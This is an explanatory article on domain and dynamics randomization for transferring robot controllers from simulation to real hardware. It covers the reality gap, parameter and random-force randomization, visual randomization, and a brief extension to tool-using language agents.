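# Domain and dynamics randomization for transferring learned robot controllers from simulation to reality

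## Why controllers trained in simulation fail on real machines

Robot controllers trained in a single simulator often fail when copied onto a real robot, even if engineers set the simulator as accurately as they can. Domain randomization tries to prevent this by training the controller in thousands of simulators with different settings, such as a heavier robot or a slipperier floor. Engineers hope that the real robot and its surroundings will lie somewhere within the range these settings cover.

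### Reinforcement learning in a simulator

Most of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning that works by trial and error. The state *s* describes the robot and its surroundings at a given moment, including joint angles, speeds and the position of the object in the gripper. The robot's sensors give only a partial and noisy view of this state, called the observation. The policy π is the learned controller, a function from observations, or their recent history, to actions such as target positions for the motors. It is now usually a neural network with adjustable weights θ. The dynamics, $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, give the probability of each next state after action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. They come from physics on a real machine and from a program in a simulator.

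The designer also writes a reward function, which gives each step a number: so much for forward speed, minus something for a fall. One run, from a starting state until a fall, a success or a time limit, is an episode. Its return is the sum of its rewards, in which a discount factor γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. The quality of a policy in an environment *M* is its expected return:

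$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

In each training iteration, the program runs the policy for many episodes, identifies which actions preceded high returns, and adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely.

The loop needs a great many episodes, and a real robot can only produce them in real time. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, gives figures from evolutionary robotics, an older relative of reinforcement learning that breeds controllers by mutation and selection. An earlier team needed 65 hours to evolve simple collision avoidance directly on a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. Jakobi's own task took about 1,000 generations. Running them on the robot would have taken more than 17 months, but a workstation of the time simulated them in about four hours. Simulation's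 advantage has since grown. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training in 4,096 simulated environments at once.

Besides being faster, simulation avoids the practical problems of training on a real robot. Batteries run down, parts break, and someone has to return the robot to its starting point after every trial. A half-trained policy can also wreck the machine or hurt a bystander. According to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), training takes place mainly in simulators because of scarce real-world data and the consequences of harmful actions.

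### How training exploits a simulator's errors

Training increases a policy's return in the simulator whether that return comes from correct physics or from simulator errors, so the policy can end up depending on those errors.

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers to drive a simulated Khepera robot around a room without hitting anything. In a simulator without noise, one controller earned a high score by turning exactly ninety degrees every time, which kept the robot going round the room forever even though the controller ignored the sensors on one side. The real Khepera never turns exactly ninety degrees, so small errors took it off this path and it ran into objects on its blind side.

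Friction is hard to model, and Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) note in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that simulators often have too little of it. A policy trained in such a simulator may send motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

The differences between simulator and world are one thing, and the damage they do to a particular policy is another. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give each its own formula. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment $M_s$ and the real one $M_r$, and it has two main components, dynamics and perception:

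$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim M_r}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_r}\left[D\left(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right]$$

Here *D* is some measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and *O* is the sensor model, which gives the observations that a state produces. Both formulas average over situations that occur in the real environment. The performance gap belongs to one policy:

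$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left|J_{M_s}(\pi) - J_{M_r}(\pi)\right|$$

The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large. For example, a robot might have to move a block one metre across a table whose friction coefficient is 0.4 in simulation but 0.6 in reality. One policy gives the block a single shove at the speed that carries it exactly one metre in simulation. Sliding distance is inversely proportional to the friction coefficient, so on the real table the block stops after 67 centimetres. Another policy keeps pushing until the camera shows the block at the mark, so it succeeds on both tables despite the same friction error.

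This is why Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary. They state the aim of transfer as minimizing the performance gap. Taken literally, this aim is too weak, because a walking robot that falls over at its first step in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero. Engineers want a high return on the real machine, and a small gap is useful because it makes the return in simulation a fair forecast of the real return.

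### Where the reality gap comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the sources into four groups.

- Dynamics. Simulators usually treat the robot's links as perfectly rigid and simplify contact between surfaces, and engineers can only estimate values such as mass and friction. Few simulators model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and takes some of the motors' torque with it. A typical symptom is a grasp that holds in simulation and slips in reality.
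- Sensing. Many simulators add noise of constant strength, independent from one moment to the next. Real sensor noise depends on temperature, motion and the surface in view, and successive errors resemble each other. A policy that has only met the simple kind may fail on the real kind.
- Actuation. In most simulators a motor delivers the commanded torque at once and in proportion. Real motors lag, gears have play, and the drive electronics cap the current. The robot's movements turn jerky or unstable, above all at high speed.
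- System design. Messages between computers arrive late or not at all, control loops run at a different rate from the simulated ones, and engineers add safety devices such as virtual walls that the simulator lacks. A policy may then fail to react properly when such a wall stops the arm.

The four groups need different treatment. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that varying the look of simulated images cannot by itself repair errors in dynamics or in the execution of commands. Each group also includes both wrong parameter values and effects that the simulator doesn't model. An engineer can change a wrong friction coefficient, but if the simulator has no model of gear play, there is no value to change. Such missing effects cause some of the failures that are hardest to fix.

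### Training on the average over many simulators

Domain randomization varies the simulator's parameters (masses, friction coefficients, delays, surface colours) during training. These parameters form a vector ξ with a chosen probability distribution p(ξ), called the training distribution. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a new ξ from p(ξ), sets the simulator to those values and runs the policy until the episode ends. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), a recent example on a humanoid robot with extra limbs, randomizes several parameters for each episode, including the delay between command and movement (0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 milliseconds) and the motor strength (within five percent of nominal).

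Muratore and colleagues write the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_\xi(s_t, a_t)\right]\right]$$

where τ is the trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode. The inner expectation averages over chance within one simulator, for example over starting positions. Ordinary reinforcement learning has that one already. The outer expectation, over simulators, is what randomization adds.

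If friction in the block example varies uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7, the shove that was perfect at 0.4 sends the block anywhere from 57 centimetres to 1.33 metres, and no other single shove does well across the range. Pushing until the block arrives works at every setting, so it has the higher average return, and training favours it without anyone needing to know that the real value is 0.6. Muratore and colleagues describe the effect as regularization because it keeps the policy from overfitting to any one simulator. They also offer a Bayesian reading, in which p(ξ) represents the engineer's uncertainty about the real machine.

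Because training maximizes the average return across settings, a policy can do badly in rare settings if it does well enough in common ones. Another approach maximizes the lowest return over a set of settings instead.

Engineers can shrink the reality gap by making the simulator more accurate. They can model more effects or use system identification, which estimates the simulator's parameters from the real machine's recorded behaviour. Domain randomization instead trains a policy whose return depends less on whatever gap remains.

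According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually build a simulator close to the real system, calibrate it, and then randomize around the calibrated version, so that the variations have a good chance of covering the real machine.

### From noisy simulators to standard practice

In 1992, the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Jakobi and colleagues tested this with their Khepera robot. They built a simulator from careful measurements of the robot and evolved controllers for two tasks with no noise, with noise at the level they had measured, and with twice that level. They did five evolutionary runs for each combination of task and noise level, thirty in all. Then they loaded the controllers onto the real robot and scored, out of ten, how closely its behaviour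 matched the simulation.

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers gave these marks by eye, with only five runs per cell. The cause of one failure is more instructive than the averages. A controller from the double-noise simulator found the light almost perfectly there but was useless on the real robot, where it jittered from side to side. When the robot faced the light, both sensor readings were just below the level that would drive the wheels forward, and in simulation the excess noise kept pushing them above it. The controller had evolved to rely on that noise, the same kind of problem as evolved reliance on the exact right angle.

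Two years later, Jakobi concluded that the simulator should vary from trial to trial, because controllers can rely on noise that is present in every trial. He slightly varied the features a controller needs, so that it would tolerate errors in them. He varied the features it should ignore so widely that no controller could benefit from using them.

Jakobi's test was a T-shaped maze in which a Khepera robot passes a light on its left or right and must later turn towards that side. The simulator was deliberately crude. It had about 300 lines of code and two look-up tables, ignored momentum, and replaced the T-junction with a jump between two straight corridors. Each simulated trial had a new corridor width, starting angle, wheel-speed error and sensor response, and a controller's score was its average over ten trials. This average estimates the objective of domain randomization from ten samples.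 Despite the large reality gap, the evolved network completed all sixty trials on the real robot, including twenty in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, although the simulated corridors were never narrower than 13 centimetres. However, the robot was small and slow, and Jakobi and colleagues had considered it easier to simulate than most. Jakobi also noted that with too much variation, no reliable controller evolves.

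The method became standard between 2017 and 2018. Sadeghi and Levine trained a drone to fly indoors using synthetic hallways. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector purely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter. They suggest in their abstract that the real world may look to the model like "just another variation". Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, credit Tobin and colleagues with popularizing the method for perception and Peng and colleagues (2018) with popularizing it for dynamics.

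Deep networks, fast parallel simulators and harder tasks distinguish the recent work from the early work better than direct changes to the simulator's parameters, which Muratore and colleagues see as the main difference. Their distinction fits the 1995 experiment, which only added noise to sensors and motors, but it fits Jakobi's maze less well, because corridor widths and sensor constants changed with every trial.

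In papers from 2025 and 2026, randomization is routine, at least for legged robots. Scheuch (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Locomotion Tasks on Legged Robots*, a student thesis that surveys more than 250 papers, found it in over 80 implementations, more than any other technique. *FADA* (2026) calls it "now standard" in humanoid locomotion and whole-body control, but says that broad randomization often yields an overly conservative policy. *SwingBot* (2026), in which a humanoid learns to swing by its arms, describes it as a key ingredient of transfer. The choice of parameters to randomize still depends on the robot. In *HuMBLE* (2026), the researchers added joint friction to the randomized parameters because the ankle of one robot, the Atlas R1, tended to stick before it moved.

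## Randomizing the physics: what is varied, how often and how widely

Dynamics randomization is domain randomization applied to a simulator's physics, motors, delays and sensor noise. Engineers must decide which parameters to vary, how often to draw new values, and how far those values can differ from the best estimates. Muratore and colleagues consider these details crucial but note that papers rarely discuss them.

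### One training episode

At the start of each episode, the training program draws the parameter vector ξ, which might specify a robot eight percent heavier than the real one, a slippery floor and a delay of 16 milliseconds. The robot's starting position usually varies too. At each step, the program computes an observation from the simulated state, adds sensor noise, passes the result to the policy and applies the policy's action to the motors. After many episodes, it updates the policy's weights.

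In the basic method, the policy never receives ξ because it would not be available on the real robot. The observations reflect ξ only indirectly, for example when a leg moves more slowly than commanded.

A simulation can reproduce a delay by storing recent actions in a buffer and sending the motors an older one. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* to train a policy for TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 centimetres tall and weighs 100 kilograms. The policy issues an action every 8 milliseconds, so a lag of two steps is a delay of 16 milliseconds.

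Randomization makes it harder to update the controller's weights well, because a low return can come from a bad action or an unlucky draw of the randomized physics. Many training programs include a critic, a second network that predicts returns and is used only during training. Cha and colleagues give their critic the exact disturbances acting on the simulated robot so that its predictions stay accurate under heavy randomization.

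### What engineers vary

Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, describe one set-up in unusual detail. They trained policies for a Sawyer, a seven-joint robot arm, on three tasks: reaching a point just above a table, pushing a puck across the table to a goal, and tilting a plate so that a puck slides to a goal. They varied the following quantities, though not all of them in every task.

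| Part of the simulation | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Robot body | Link masses; damping, friction and rotor inertia of the joints |
| Control | Controller gains; rates of the control and feedback loops |
| Sensing | Strength of the noise; delay of the observations |
| Objects | Mass, size and friction of the puck |
| Effects missing from the simulator | Random noise on the actions |

Many of these parameters occur once per joint or link, so the total was 56 for reaching and 67 for pushing. The last row uses noise as a makeshift substitute for effects such as gear play.

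Researchers vary similar parameters for walking robots. *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization* (Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier projects that varied the robot's centre of mass, motor torque limits, link lengths and gravity, and that applied random forces to its body. Muratore and colleagues write that most papers on walking emphasize the terrain and the contact model, and that drones benefit from simulated gusts of wind.

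The ranges differ greatly in width. *Humanoid SRL* varied motor strength by only five percent. To test how much change a four-legged robot could tolerate, Campanaro and colleagues varied its body mass from 22 to 65 kilograms (nominally 27) and the ground's friction coefficient from 0.2 to 0.8 (nominally 0.5).

The shape of the distribution also matters. Valassakis and colleagues used a uniform distribution for most fixed ranges and a log-uniform one for factors that multiply a nominal value. If a factor runs from one half to two, a uniform distribution puts two thirds of the draws above one, so the typical simulated robot is heavier or stiffer than the nominal one. A log-uniform distribution over the same range puts half the draws above one and half below.

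Not every parameter needs to be randomized. The mass of an ideal rolling ball does not affect its motion, for example, but the length of a pendulum strongly affects how it must be balanced. Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with a few parameters already known to be important. They also suggest including one with a visible effect, such as the size of an object, so that the engineer can check by eye that the program applies the values it samples.

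### Values fixed for an episode and noise redrawn at every step

Training programs usually draw masses and friction coefficients once per episode and sensor noise at every step, because a robot's mass hardly changes as it moves, while the error in its sensor readings changes constantly. Muratore and colleagues describe drawing parameters once per episode as the most common approach, but say it lacks a rigorous theoretical justification.

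Changing physical parameters at every step would make returns vary much more, and many simulators would have to rebuild the scene each time. It can also create spurious motion. Muratore and colleagues give the example of a stack of cubes whose sizes change while their positions stay the same, so neighbouring cubes lose contact or overlap. A program can rearrange the stack once, at the start, but if it did so at every step, the cubes would appear to move by themselves.

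The two schedules also train different skills. Suppose a program adds a random torque between −*L* and +*L* to one joint for 100 steps. If it draws the torque once and holds it, the accumulated push has a root-mean-square value of about 58*L*. If it draws a new torque at every step, most of the pushes cancel, and the value is only about 5.8*L*. A policy can handle the rapid noise by reacting to each small error, but it has to counteract the constant torque for the whole episode.

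Campanaro and colleagues write that noise redrawn at every step makes a policy more reactive, while a constant offset teaches it to adapt to a lasting change in the robot.

### Peng's pushing task

In 2018, Peng and colleagues had a robot arm push an object across a table. They trained the policies only in simulation, with randomized dynamics, and then ran them on the real arm. The arm reliably moved the object to its target from random starting positions, about as well as in simulation, and it tolerated considerable calibration errors.

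Peng and colleagues credited this to adaptation. Their recurrent policy had a memory, which let it respond to how the arm and the object had moved so far. A feedforward policy without any history chooses each action from the current observation alone, so it can't use how an object moved under earlier pushes to tell whether it is heavy or light.

Valassakis and colleagues later included a pushing task in their comparison of which transfer methods work in practice, and got much weaker results with the same approach. They concluded that published reports of successful transfer understate the tuning involved. To keep the comparison fair, they allowed at most two rounds of adjustment after seeing how a policy performed on the real robot.

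With full randomization, Valassakis and colleagues' feedforward and recurrent policies each succeeded in 33 percent of real pushing trials. In the reaching task, adding memory hurt performance. The feedforward policy reached the goal in 62 percent of trials and the recurrent one in 14 percent. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that episodes of six to eight seconds may be too short for a policy to infer the dynamics, or that the recurrent networks needed more tuning. Their result doesn't refute Peng's, since the robots, settings and amounts of tuning differed, but it shows that adding memory isn't enough to make a policy adapt.

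### Random forces in place of parameters

Valassakis and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, random force injection. The simulator keeps one fixed set of parameters, and at every time step the program adds a random force to each direction in which the robot or object can move:

$$M(q)\,\dot v + c(q,v) = \tau + \sum_k J_k^{T}(q)\,f_k + f_r, \qquad f_r \sim U(-f_{\lim}, f_{\lim})$$

The left side contains the mass matrix *M*, the positions *q* and velocities *v*, and *c*, which combines gravity and the forces that arise from the motion itself. The right side contains the motor torques τ, external forces such as contact with the table, and the random force $f_r$. The engineer chooses only the limits $f_{\lim}$, which are 7 to 13 numbers depending on the task. Tuning them took a few hours, compared with several days for full randomization.

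The next table shows the success rates of the feedforward policies on the real arm. Each rate for reaching and pushing is based on 21 trials, and each rate for sliding is based on seven.

| Training simulator | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 19% | 19% | 0% |
| Full randomization | 62% | 33% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delay | 71% | 38% | 0% |

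Random forces did best on all three tasks, although the 14 percent success rate in the sliding task reflects a single success. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that, with little tuning, random forces work at least as well as full randomization and are far easier to set up. A team that spent months tuning the randomization ranges might well get a different ranking.

It may seem odd that random pushes can stand in for a wrong mass or a wrong friction coefficient. Consider a forearm half a metre long, held horizontally, with an extra kilogram at its end. Gravity then adds a torque of about 4.9 newton-metres at the elbow. A simulator with no extra kilogram but with this torque would hold the arm in the same way. Cha and colleagues generalize the point. They move every effect of the changed parameters to one side of the equation of motion. In condensed form, the result is

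$$\tau_{\text{nom}}(s,\ddot q) = \tau_{\text{motor}} + \Delta\tau(s;\xi)$$

The left side adds up the torques that inertia, velocity-dependent forces, gravity and contact require in the nominal simulator when the joints accelerate at $\ddot q$. All the randomization is now in the last term, an additional torque at the joints, so drawing a new ξ means drawing a new torque function.

However, this torque depends on the state *s*. If the forearm points 60 degrees upwards, the extra kilogram adds only half as much torque as before, and it adds some more torque when the arm speeds up. A purely random force doesn't depend on the state in this way, so it can only roughly imitate a changed mass.

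Campanaro and colleagues closed part of this gap for walking robots. They first found that with random forces above 5 newtons or torques above 3 newton-metres on its body, their four-legged robot, an ANYmal C, learned to hop on all four legs at once, a wasteful gait unsuited to the real machine. They therefore applied random torques only to the joints. In half of the simulators they redrew these torques at every control step, and in the other half they drew a constant offset for each episode. They had to tune only two numbers, the limits of the two kinds of torque.

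They compared this mixture with plain random forces and with what was then the standard method, broad randomization plus a neural network that imitates the robot's motors. In a second simulator, the robot had eight seconds to walk 2.5 metres forward and up stairs. They changed one parameter at a time and ran 50 trials at each value. When they varied the body's mass, the mixture's success rate averaged 53 percent higher than with plain random forces. With an unmodelled robot arm mounted on the robot's back, the advantage grew to about 62 percent. The constant offset alone did about as well as the mixture. This fits the calculation above, because extra body mass is a lasting error and rapid noise does little to prepare a controller for it.

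The mixture often performed very close to the standard method and sometimes better. The comparison probably favoured the standard method, because the test simulator included a motor network that only the standard policy had been trained with. Campanaro and colleagues then ran the mixture's policies on a real ANYmal C and on a smaller robot, the Unitree A1. Both walked stably, the ANYmal over rough ground, but the researchers give no success rates and no real-world comparison with full randomization.

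Campanaro and colleagues argue that random torques also account for delays, because they make a joint reach its target sooner or later than it should. The later *HiLo* (2025), which trains a humanoid robot to move like a person, uses the same random torques and offsets but adds an explicit action delay, on the grounds that the torques alone don't account for the motors' slow response.

Cha and colleagues go further by making the torque depend on the robot's state. At the start of each episode, they assign random weights to a small neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a bounded torque for each joint. Every episode therefore has its own consistent but arbitrary error in the physics. They don't train this network or fit it to data. They report that the resulting policies withstood unfamiliar conditions better than policies from existing methods, both in simulation and on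 the real TOCABI robot. They expect such networks to cover effects for which the simulator has no parameter, such as complex friction inside a gearbox.

### How wide the ranges should be

Training in a simulator with fixed parameters, which amounts to a randomization range of zero width, can produce controllers that fail abruptly on hardware. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a controller to swing a pendulum upright by driving the cart it hangs from back and forth. It worked in a simulator without noise or randomization. In the laboratory, it switched the motor voltage between nearly −10 and +10 volts within a twentieth of a second, the cart slipped, and a plastic wheel broke in less than two seconds. Yet a controller that only had to keep the pendulum balanced, also trained without randomization,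 worked on the same hardware. How widely the parameters need to vary therefore depends on the task as well as on the simulator's errors. For the swing-up, Xu and Tran later drew parameters uniformly around their nominal values and widened the margins as training went on. The new controller succeeded, but they had also added a filter that smooths the voltage, so the success can't be attributed to randomization alone.

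When many parameters are randomized, some of the real robot's values can fall outside their ranges even if each range looks generous on its own. If an engineer is 95 percent sure of each range for 67 independent parameters, the chance that all the real values lie within their ranges is 0.95 to the power of 67, or about three percent. A miss is often harmless because some parameters hardly matter, but this low probability explains why engineers are tempted to widen every range.

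Width has a price, though, which is easiest to see with the block from the previous section, which has to slide exactly one metre. A policy that can only give it a single shove, without knowing the friction, must choose one speed for all tables. If the friction coefficient lies between *a* and *b*, the best such shove can still miss by

$$\frac{b-a}{b+a}\ \text{metres}$$

The error is 12.5 centimetres when friction ranges from 0.35 to 0.45, and 40 centimetres when it ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. It arises because the policy must act the same way at every friction value. A policy that can observe the block and keep pushing avoids this error. Memory can also help, by letting the policy infer the friction from the block's first movements.

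Caution is often the best option for a policy that can't correct itself in this way. Valassakis and colleagues reason that a policy without memory should take small actions under strong randomization, so that it can recover if something moves further than expected. The results of their sliding task fit this reasoning. On the real robot, the policy trained with full randomization never dropped the puck from the plate, but it never brought it to the goal either. The policy trained with random forces dropped the puck in four of seven trials and reached the goal once.

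Randomizing too widely can also harm training. In the pushing task, the feedforward policy trained in the fixed simulator succeeded every time in simulation, while the one trained in the fully randomized simulator succeeded 55 percent of the time. Each policy was tested in simulators as varied as those it had trained in, so part of the drop reflects a harder test, but the randomized policy clearly hadn't mastered its own training distribution. With extreme randomization, as Jakobi noted, training produces no reliable controller.

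In practice engineers find the width largely by trial and error. Valassakis and colleagues broke their own procedure into three stages.

- They guessed initial ranges from experience, from typical values for the materials and from how the simulation looked.
- They wrote a simple fixed controller and ran it several times on the real robot and in the randomized simulator. Then they adjusted the ranges until the simulated movements varied about as much as the real ones.
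- They trained a policy, tried it on the real robot, adjusted the ranges again if necessary and retrained.

The second stage bases the width of the randomization on measurements. Muratore and colleagues similarly recommend matching noise to the precision with which the robot can estimate its state, since weaker noise is pointless and much stronger noise makes learning fail. The third stage uses the real robot's performance to choose the next simulator, so the engineers learn from real data even when the policy never trains on any. Other methods automate the search by widening ranges as the policy improves or by fitting the distribution to recordings from the robot.

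### Combinations that no real machine could have

Most training programs draw each parameter independently, which can produce robots that couldn't exist. A rigid body, for example, has three principal moments of inertia, which measure how strongly it resists turning about three perpendicular axes, and none of them can exceed the sum of the other two. Even modest changes can break this rule. A flat part might have moments of 1, 1 and 1.8. If the program lowers the first two by 20 percent and raises the third by 20 percent, it gets 0.8, 0.8 and 2.16, which is physically impossible because the first two add up to only 1.6.

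Physically impossible values can make the simulator unstable, and so can some possible ones. Very light parts, for instance, lead to equations that standard solvers handle poorly. Valassakis and colleagues found that certain combinations of values made their simulator behave so destructively that learning suffered badly. They also found that the effect of one parameter depended on the values of all the others, so they couldn't tune the ranges one at a time.

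Engineers can avoid some physically implausible values by choosing carefully which quantities to draw at random. If the program draws a single density factor and multiplies mass and inertia by it, the three moments of inertia keep their proportions. If it draws the logarithm of a mass, the mass can't be negative. However, Muratore and colleagues note that most existing methods can't guarantee physical plausibility. They also had found no evidence that implausible physics helps, although very unrealistic colours and textures do help when engineers randomize images.

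### The same idea for language agents

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies domain randomization to language models that call software tools, such as a search function or a booking system. It varies the text the model works with instead of masses and friction, using typing errors, rewordings, decoy tools with the same name as the right one, and misleading descriptions of a tool's cost or speed. Zhou and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 examples disturbed in 16 such ways, and compared it with a model trained by the same method on clean examples. Accuracy on undisturbed tasks was practically the same, 64.3 against 63.8 percent, while accuracy on disturbed tasks rose from 40.4 to 46.3 percent. Misleading descriptions lowered the new model's accuracy by 33 percentage points instead of 45, but decoy tools did as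 much damage as before. Tool failures such as timeouts, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training, lowered it by 23 points instead of 31.5. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to greater persistence, because the model gave up less often after an error. It also made slightly more wrong calls, about 460 instead of 428, so some of that persistence went into repeating mistakes. The tests covered only single requests, and the researchers trained only one size of model this way.

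## Randomizing what the cameras see

Visual randomization applies domain randomization to the images that a simulator renders. A robot that finds objects by camera needs it because simulated images differ from real ones in many small ways, such as the grain of a tabletop or the colour of the daylight. Aljalbout and colleagues still list photorealistic rendering among the open problems of transfer. Visual randomization avoids that problem by varying the simulated images so much that a model trained on them ignores most of the differences from real ones.

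### What changes from image to image

For each training image, the program picks new random visual settings, renders the scene, and stores the picture with the correct answer, such as the position of an object. The simulator's data includes the exact answer, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

Tobin and colleagues covered the table, the floor, the robot and every object with random plain colours, gradients between two colours, or checkerboard patterns. They also varied the number and position of the lights, added up to ten distracting objects, and moved the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres.

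Later teams added more effects. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes the OpenAI system in which a robot hand turns the faces of a Rubik's cube while three cameras film it. The team's program also varied how glossy and metallic the surfaces looked. It then changed the contrast and white balance of the rendered image and added grain and glare.

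Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, used 920 lighting conditions, each turned to a random angle, and 957 surface textures. In half the cases, they replaced the texture with a plain random colour. They also blurred the images, shifted the colours and turned five percent of the images grey.

### Why unrealistic pictures can work

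A model trained on one rendering of a scene can use any regularity in it, including accidental ones. Suppose a model must estimate the position *y* of a block along a table, where *y* has mean zero and variance one. The block's edges in the image give a slightly inaccurate measurement, *g* = *y* + ε, where ε has variance σ². A lamp stands at one end of the table, so the block's brightness also depends on its position: *c* = *ky*, with *k* = 1 if the lamp is on the right and *k* = −1 if it is on the left. The model combines the two:

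$$\hat y = w_g\, g + w_c\, c$$

If the simulated lamp is always on the right, brightness equals position, so training puts all the weight on brightness and reaches zero error. In a real room with the lamp on the left, this model places every block at the mirror image of its true position.

If the program instead puts the lamp on either side at random, the average of *k* is zero and brightness no longer correlates with position. The best weights become

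$$w_c = 0, \qquad w_g = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

The model now uses only the edges, and its mean squared error is σ²/(1+σ²) wherever the lamp is. With σ = 0.1, that is about one percent of the variance of *y*. Randomization therefore slightly increases the model's error in simulation but greatly reduces it in the real room.

For the same reason, the colours needn't be realistic. They only have to vary independently of the answer, and random checkered patterns do that as well as photographs of wood. A program can also easily generate hundreds of thousands of these patterns.

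In the 1990s, Jakobi proposed widely varying what a controller should ignore and only slightly varying what it needs. This rule also applies to images. A detector that recognizes a block by its shape doesn't need colour, so Tobin and colleagues varied the block's colour when training theirs. On a Rubik's cube, however, the sticker colours distinguish the faces, so one of the randomizers that Akkaya and colleagues list shifts a material's hue only within a limited radius.

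### Finding blocks and flying down corridors

Tobin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of eight geometric shapes, including a cone, a cube and a pyramid. Each detector estimated the object's coordinates from a single webcam picture. The height of the table was fixed, so the task was in effect to find a point on a plane.

They tested the detectors on 480 real pictures, 60 per shape. In a third of them the object stood alone, in a third it stood among other objects, and in a third another object also partly hid it. They left the lighting uncontrolled, and cables and tape lay on the floor. They then trained versions of the detectors without parts of the randomization, using 20,000 images for each. The table gives the average error on real pictures in centimetres.

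| Training images | Object alone | Among other objects | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full randomization | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Without image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Without camera movement | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Without distracting objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Image noise made almost no difference, but a detector trained without clutter failed in cluttered scenes. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell markedly when the images used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures and lights. With 1,000 sets, 10,000 images worked about as well as 1,000 images, so new textures helped more than new object positions.

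The detectors were still several times less accurate on real pictures than on simulated ones, where the error was 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres. The researchers also reported only the best of several training configurations for each experiment. Even so, a Fetch robot using two of the best detectors and standard motion-planning software picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. With a ninth detector, for a tin of Spam, the robot grasped the tin in nine of ten attempts among groceries that had not appeared in training.

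These experiments give more direct evidence for using varied images than for using unrealistic ones, because Tobin and colleagues didn't train a second detector on photorealistic images of the same table for comparison. They do mention earlier attempts in which realistic colour rendering alone had limited success on real robots.

Díez and Aznar (2026), in *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation*, describe Sadeghi and Levine's indoor drone, which uses a neural network to predict the probability of a collision from its camera's colour images and chooses its velocity accordingly. Sadeghi and Levine trained the network by reinforcement learning in simulated interiors whose surfaces and lighting changed constantly, so it had to recognize open space from its geometry. The network then guided a real quadrotor through buildings without having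 trained on any real flights.

Tobin and colleagues point out that Sadeghi and Levine, unlike them, chose from about 200 prepared materials, most of them realistic, and that avoiding walls demands much less precision than grasping. The drone's network was also pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of real photographs, before it trained on simulated images. Tobin and colleagues had expected to need pretraining too, but with enough simulated images, detectors that began from random weights did nearly as well.

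### OpenAI's test without randomization

Akkaya and colleagues trained a network to estimate the position, orientation and face angles of the Rubik's cube from three simultaneous images. They then trained the same network without the randomization. They trained each version three times and reported the best run.

| Training | Tested on | Orientation error | Position error | Error in top-face angle |
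|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | Simulated images | 6.52° | 2.6 mm | 11.95° |
| Randomized | Real images | 7.81° | 6.5 mm | 15.92° |
| Not randomized | Simulated images | 3.95° | 3.0 mm | 8.56° |
| Not randomized | Real images | 128.83° | 69.4 mm | 85.33° |

An orientation error of 128.83 degrees is no better than a random guess, since two random orientations differ by 126.5 degrees on average. The position error exceeds the width of the cube, roughly 57 millimetres. Yet in simulation, this network had estimated orientation better than the one trained on randomized images, so its simulated score did not predict the failure. Other design choices mattered much less. When the researchers removed their scheme for balancing the network's training goals, the real-world orientation error rose only to 19.1 degrees.

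This test removed all the visual randomization at once, so it can't separate the effect of textures from that of lights or camera positions. It also required a lot of computing. The network trained on 300,000 batches of 768 images, about 230 million images, with 16 graphics processors used only for rendering.

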